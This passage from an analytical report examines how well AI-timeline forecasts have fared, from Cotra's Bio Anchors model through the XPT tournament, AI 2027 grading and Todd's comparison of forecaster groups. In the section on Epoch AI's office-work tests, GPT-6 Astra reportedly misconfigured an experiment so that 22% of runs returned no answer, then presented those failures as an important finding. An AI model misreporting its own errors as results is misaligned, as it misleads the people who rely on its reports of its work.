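Cotra then projected how fast the available computing power would grow, counting both additional hardware and better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. The model's median was in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. One major reason was that she had come to think an AI would only need to automate most AI research, rather than do almost all remote work as she had first imagined. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, rather than to events.

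### Which parameters were wrong?

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast growth rates with the real ones, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox of data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She did not account for companies training each model for longer, and she forecast that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%.

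A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. Take a target a trillion times above GPT-3, or 12 powers of ten. The time needed is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Hardware growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Combined growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (forecast) | 1.3 (forecast) | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 1.3 (forecast) | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
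| 2.8 (forecast) | 3.0 (actual) | 8.4 | 13 | 2033 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 3.0 (actual) | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's full model gave later dates because it also allowed for much larger targets and slower growth in later decades. Even so, the table shows that most of the error came from algorithms.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on the algorithms input than on any other major one.

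When Crox put the real growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour, since 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect. But that agreement doesn't show that the date is right. The growth rates have been measured, but the model also depends on how much computing power transformative AI needs, which nobody has yet tested.

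*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the whole method was unsound. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. The multiplication fails if even one guess has no connection to reality. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation. Astral Codex Ten replies that the very high and very low anchors cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result. The evolution anchor's flaw therefore matters little, but this does not show that the central anchor is right.

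Other critics found more specific faults. nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and named algorithmic progress as a weak one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AI would come before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or people would invent new ones. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thought the model gave too little weight to early dates. In December 2023 he added that even his own aggressive forecast had been too slow.

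Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky had defended the model on different grounds, valuing it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* for the range it gave. But the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by today's typical median forecast, so the early end of its range now looks doubtful too. Hobbhahn blamed part of this overconfidence on the model's use of single values for uncertain growth rates.

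A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had favoured a respectable date such as 2050. If Cotra had assumed faster progress in algorithms, she might unconsciously have changed another input to compensate. Alexander, who writes the blog, doubts this because she had only one suitable study of algorithms to use. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision had reached an earlier date by changing other inputs, so she had more freedom than Alexander implied. Neither can prove their case, but a detailed model is not automatically more objective than a guess, because social pressure could also influence the choice of inputs.

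### Early forecasts that have held up

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has expected human-level AI around 2028 since at least 2011, and in November 2026 he still thought a minimal form of AGI was more likely than not before 2028. In 2011 that date was 17 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common, so choosing it was unremarkable. Keeping it is more impressive, because a forecaster who always put AGI 17 years away would now be predicting 2043.

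Even if Legg turns out to be right, he may have been lucky. Suppose 100 people each name a date for AGI. Five have real insight and a 50% chance each of being close, and the other 95 have a 10% chance each. On average, 2.5 of the insightful people and 9.5 of the others will be close, so only about one in five of the people who are close will have real insight.

Others in the futurist circles of the 1990s and 2000s gave early dates, and many were wrong. According to the Archive, Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI able to improve itself would probably take off around 2008 or 2010. His criticism of Bio Anchors has held up much better. The Archive exaggerates how bad forecasters are, because it collects failures and unresolved forecasts but no successes. It also treats small and large misses alike. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman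 intelligence within thirty years. If AGI arrives in 2028, he will have been wrong by about five years and Simon by nearly fifty.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, is harder to put down to luck because it made many separate claims, describing the next five years one at a time. *AI 2027* later credited it with foreseeing models that reason in written steps, broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. If these three predictions were independent and each had a one in four chance, all three would come true by luck only once in 64 attempts. But Kokotajlo's own team chose these examples afterwards, and someone who made twelve such claims would get three right on average without any skill.

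A fair test of Kokotajlo's scenario would score every claim in it and compare it with every similar scenario from 2021, including forgotten ones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Without such forecasts, the scenario is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weak evidence that his date for AGI is right.

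## How accurate have forecasts made since 2022 been?

Since 2022, several organisations have asked large groups of people the same questions about AI, each tied to a specific date, and then scored the answers. This avoids the main difficulty in judging Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, because the organisers keep the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 169 experts and superforecasters took part over four months. They finished at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

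The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known. For four questions about AI, the table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
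| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither the superforecasters nor the experts foresaw the olympiad result. If their forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the squared error is 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, where 1 is the worst possible.

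Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters must have made up for their AI forecasts on other questions, probably including those about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, and experts overestimated it by more. Someone sceptical of all new technology would do badly on the AI questions and well on the climate technology ones, so overall accuracy depends partly on how many of each the organisers include.

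Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that extends the trend.

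### Metaculus's questions about AI

Open Philanthropy studied a different group, the users of Metaculus. In 2019 it had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress and offered prizes for accuracy, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. Some of these forecasts therefore predate 2022.

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a probability distribution for each question, and the study checked where in that distribution the true answer fell. Across all the questions, true answers fell about equally often in each tenth of the distribution, from below the 10th percentile to above the 90th, as they should if the forecasts are unbiased.

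But this apparent lack of bias came from errors in opposite directions. Users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though by too little to rule out chance. Their overestimates were usually large, with the true value more often below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th.

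The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The computing questions mostly concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in any six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it agrees with the results of the 2022 tournament.

Accuracy was poor overall. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers, but the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard for numerical questions. Forecasts about two years ahead were not noticeably worse than those less than a year ahead.

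### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran an opt-in forecasting survey around the start of 2025. It was answered by 421 people, many with ties to AI safety. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
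| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right and a third was seven points too high. The Cybench median was the clear miss, at 20 points too low. Epoch AI also described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it was using a result of 66.3% that has since been corrected. The correction raises the error from about 6 points to nearly 13.

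Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. People who responded after the announcement could base their forecasts on those scores, which makes the accurate FrontierMath median less impressive.

Two mistakes may explain the Cybench forecast. Some respondents noted the tasks' difficulty but did not extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were about equally accurate.

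Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were worse. The survey included questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have a Brier score of

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

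Revenue was the biggest surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, and applying that growth to Epoch AI's figure gives $22 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the error, and underestimated growth explains the rest.

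Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A median doesn't show how confident a forecaster was. In late 2024, Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked readers to give a 90% range for each of 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. If the readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges would contain the correct answer.

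Carlini could tell before the outcome was known that readers' ranges on one question were too narrow. Readers had to estimate what percentage of human entrants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. They could have answered 0% to 100%, but they gave narrow ranges that differed so much that no possible result falls inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong, when only about a tenth should be.

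Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions, among both enthusiasts and sceptics. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025, more than a year before the earlier of the two forecast dates. Others gave ranges for AI programming ability that ended below the middle of the field, although existing models could probably already do better.

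### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough measurable predictions to estimate how fast the world is moving along the path it describes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, call this the pace of progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. The increase took six months instead of two, so it happened at about a third of the scenario's pace.

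OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon received two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario implied.

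In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. That figure depends on how they averaged. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less important than what AI could do with it. So they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

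A pace can be turned into dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this becomes

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

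They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. The two gradings are not directly comparable, because the later one left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The benchmark predictions included the poor SWE-bench forecast, so removing it would tend to raise the grade. Most of the computing predictions had been on schedule, so removing them would tend to lower it.

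The scenario's worst quantitative miss in August was public concern about AI, which rose much more slowly than predicted. Uplift was also well behind, and the AI Futures Project now thinks this is largely because it overestimated uplift at the start. In a reply to a reader, it explains that METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed some developers down at the time. Uplift that started lower than the scenario assumed could grow quickly and still look late, so this grade may be too harsh.

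The descriptive predictions are harder to grade. The authors think they were right that AI would take over much of the work of coding in early 2026. Their prediction that China would merge its AI projects and give them priority for computing power in mid-2026 has not come true. The race between American companies is also closer than they expected, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

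The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions, but it publishes each prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can average them differently. One reader pointed out that revenue and test scores are easy to check, but nobody can yet verify many of the scenario's claims about whether its AIs have the goals their makers intended.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third among the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey, but she predicted revenue of $17 billion and the result was about $30 billion. In mid-January 2026, she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

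The record was then just under five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 could sometimes complete 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. By early March, Cotra had published a new guess of more than 100 hours on Planned Obsolescence.

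Cotra's March correction may prove as inaccurate as her original January forecast. In November, the best public models had a time horizon of about 40 working hours, which is near the top of her January range and well below the March figure. The comparison is rough because METR has added new tasks since those forecasts.

Her revenue forecast also looks too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Her forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 over the year was closer. Lifland and colleagues used a value of 161 in August, slightly behind that pace. An outsider could have concluded that AI progress in 2026 was fast or ordinary, depending on which of her forecasts they checked.

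Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the easier five by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the harder five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her mid-August view of them.

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
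| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a good ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

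If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, with about 60% of the time gone, it had completed four, if the doubtful cases are counted as done. That is roughly 30% faster than predicted, at the lower end of her estimate of 30% to 50%. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics and about on schedule in logistics and video.

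### Todd's comparison of groups

The broadest comparison so far is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the only group he found to have been mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

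Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
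| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests in the table, so the typical panellist's forecasts missed by more than his did. He did better on the time horizon, and his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looks reasonable. For three of the five forecasts he scored, the result fell within his stated range. For the other two, he expected much slower progress than occurred.

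The FrontierMath forecasts are especially odd because the AI Digest respondents had already made a more accurate one. They predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was right. Todd joined LEAP about eight months after that survey opened and gave a lower figure for a date a year later. The AI Digest survey mostly attracted people who already expected rapid progress, and that bias, if it was one, made them more accurate on this question.

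Todd identifies two mistakes of his own. He was unsure whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought about test scores in terms of points gained, when low scores tend to multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% is the same kind of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a score of 10% to rise by only two points will be far too low.

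Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, although its range was also wide. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP.

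The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported.

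Todd also missed this, having given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Predictions that came too early

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. That delay of at most a year is small compared with an error of 28 years, but it means events can take three times as long as the leaders say. Whether they are "only a little" too optimistic therefore depends on whether the error is measured in months or as a proportion of the predicted time.

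In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that AI was producing more than a quarter of Google's new code. When the six months ended in September, the blog post *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. By either estimate, the six-month prediction was clearly wrong.

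Eighteen months from March 2025 is September 2026. Anthropic says that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, so the prediction came close to fitting Todd's rule at Amodei's own company. But Amodei was talking about code in general, and other companies adopt new tools at different speeds.

Even a correct prediction about lines of code would not have meant that AI was doing 90% of the work. Software engineer Colton Voege told Michigan Public (2025) that AI was "really good at shortcutting certain things", a much weaker claim. In January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Amodei made the more demanding prediction that AI might do most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months (by January 2027 at the latest).

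Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online record of prominent predictions, marks this as a miss. *AI 2027* made a more modest prediction for the same year, that general-purpose agents would be unreliable and not widely used, while specialised coding agents would begin to change how programmers work. Kokotajlo's team thinks this was right, and Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Much the same events count against Altman and in favour of Kokotajlo's team because "join the workforce" suggests something closer to replacing an employee.

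Musk's prediction is easier to judge. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he was still predicting in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, but no such system had appeared by then.

By early September 2026, the ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions and marked only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. One of the four misses, that radiologists would be obsolete, predates 2022. A 20% success rate sounds much worse than Todd's verdict, but the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, and modest forecasts rarely attract attention. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, got five of ten predictions right in its latest completed set, according to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*. One of the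 failures was a prediction that a video game built around generative AI would be a hit.

### What forecasters tend to get wrong

| Quantity | Usual error since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems with answers that a computer or examiner can check | Too slow, especially in mathematics |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low |
| Scores one year ahead on popular benchmarks | Mixed |
| AI taking over whole jobs or most of an activity | Too early, when company leaders made the forecast |
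| Public concern about AI | Too high |
| Effects on GDP and employment | About right so far |

The forecasts for benchmarks and jobs broadly fit the common summary that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly. Revenue does not fit it, because customers have spent more than almost anyone expected, though higher prices may explain some of the difference.

Progress has been fastest where success is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. Forecasters will therefore look too cautious in a survey made up mostly of mathematics and programming questions, but may look too bold in one about weddings, robots and office jobs.

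Starting scores may also help explain why forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath in the LEAP survey but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey. A score of 2% can rise far more than forecasters expect, while a score of 72% can rise by only 28 points.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on how the outcome is measured. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result that seems to prove Cowen right. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the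 test compares AI with human forecasts frozen at one moment, although superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but if its description is right, Silver's prediction may still turn out to be correct.

Grading forecasts before their deadline can also create a bias. In October 2026, Todd assessed several forecasts for the end of that year. An underestimate is clear as soon as AI passes the forecast, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until the year ends, so early grading finds underestimates first. The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions had reached their deadline, and its benchmark results were much more balanced than Todd's.

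Todd's examples are also not fully independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Navier–Stokes result all depend on the same improvement in reasoning about problems with checkable answers, so they are closer to one large surprise than to three. His conclusion that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow is well supported for that kind of reasoning and for revenue. The evidence is much weaker for work that is harder to check, where fewer forecasts have reached their target dates and several of the best-known ones expected progress too soon.

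## Does a good short-term record make an AGI date credible?

Most forecasts scored since 2022 concern test results or revenue one or two years ahead. The leading AGI dates have not come due, so readers often judge them by how well the same forecasters did on the short-term questions. That works only if skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting AGI.

An AGI date usually combines an estimate of when AI will reach some measurable level with an estimate of how long it will then take to reach AGI. A scored record tests only the first estimate. Greenblatt, for example, allowed about two years between AI completing month-long benchmark tasks and AI automating research engineering. Suppose two other forecasters share his benchmark forecast, but one allows six months for the remaining step and the other allows ten years. All three will get the same benchmark score, so a reader can't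 use the scores to choose between their dates.

### From test scores to office work

A benchmark has a clear task and a way to check the answer, but people disagree about whether AGI already exists. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath at launch, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more cautious about a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, calling it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

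In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six such models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against the criteria they would expect a human colleague to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

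A benchmark would probably not catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean one.

Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met Epoch AI's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Someone who had forecast both ECI scores perfectly would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap on office work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first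 attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to tell good research from bad without human help. This failing therefore matters more to a timeline than a poorly designed chart does.

AI may be closer to doing this work than its score of zero suggests. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. In November, two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, though they fell short of the standard for employees.

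A pass mark of 100% can also hide progress until late. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. If its chance on each rises to 99%, it will meet all 20 about 82% of the time. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mainly the easier ones. But the example shows why the number of tasks that AI can take over could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

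Results from freelance work suggest that AI is improving at open-ended tasks too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as readily as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models. Even so, a forecaster who dismisses 15.8% as low could repeat Todd's mistake with FrontierMath, where he underestimated how fast low scores can rise.

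Benchmark forecasts are some evidence about how well AI will do real work, because scores on benchmarks and on real work have risen together. An AGI date also depends on how long the gap between those scores will last. Benchmark forecasts are much weaker evidence about that, and no scored forecast has tested it.

### Does AGI have to wait for organisations to change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models.

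They also argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than AI improves, and that this will set the pace of its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to establish that a drug is safe. New treatments would therefore arrive only as fast as they could be tested. Two of the three had made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society without acting as a separate, superintelligent species.

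The usual reply is that AI research does not need society to adapt first. An Automated Coder or a SAR can exist inside one company whose staff are keen to use it, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, supports this reply. This happened while hospitals, courts and most offices still worked much as they had the year before.

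The reply succeeds against the argument about adoption, at least for milestones that one company can reach alone. Slow adoption matters more for forecasts of jobs and economic growth. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI falls somewhere between, because it requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price but does not require people to have reorganised their work around it.

The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is a harder problem for early dates, because AI research includes both. Making a training program run faster has a clear measure of success, while deciding which experiment should get a month of computing power does not. People who think companies can get most of their progress from measurable work will expect good benchmark forecasts to carry over to a SAR, but those who think progress depends mainly on choosing the right questions will not. METR's report gives some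 support to both views, because research had sped up a great deal but AI could not yet make the most significant contributions to model training without human help.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

Forecasters publish AGI dates repeatedly, so readers can at least check how they revise their forecasts. The AI Futures Project has one of the fullest public records. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo (K) and Lifland (L) for each milestone.

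| Forecast made in | Automated Coder | SAR | AGI, in the sense of TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | K: 2028; L: 2031 |
| January 2026 | K: late 2029; L: early 2032 | | K: end of 2030; L: start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | K: mid-2028; L: mid-2030 | | K: about mid-2029; L: about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | K: November 2027; L: January 2030 | K: about end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | K and L: 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the team |

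The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate. They come from subtracting a year and a half from the January dates, because the AI Futures Project said its medians for TED-AI had moved about that much earlier.

Comparing dates from different columns would exaggerate the changes. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was the end of 2030, and in August his date for an Automated Coder was November 2027. His Automated Coder date moved by only about two years over those months, but comparing the August date with the January date for AGI could produce a headline about a three-year shift.

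### When should a forecast change?

A forecaster who learns something relevant should change the forecast, though critics sometimes treat any change of date as proof of guessing. But a rational forecaster should not change it in a direction that was predictable beforehand, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is.

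Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and a report on AI progress is due next month. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the report will find an acceleration, in which case she will raise her forecast to 70%. Otherwise, she will lower it to 30%. Her expected forecast after the report is

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%,

which matches her present one. If she planned to stay at 40% when the report found no acceleration, the average would be 47.5%, and she should already be giving that figure today.

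This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030, but not to the median date. If AGI depends on a discovery that is equally likely every year, the median date can keep moving later even if the forecaster has made no mistake.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show no clear sign of drifting in a predictable direction. Its dates moved later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

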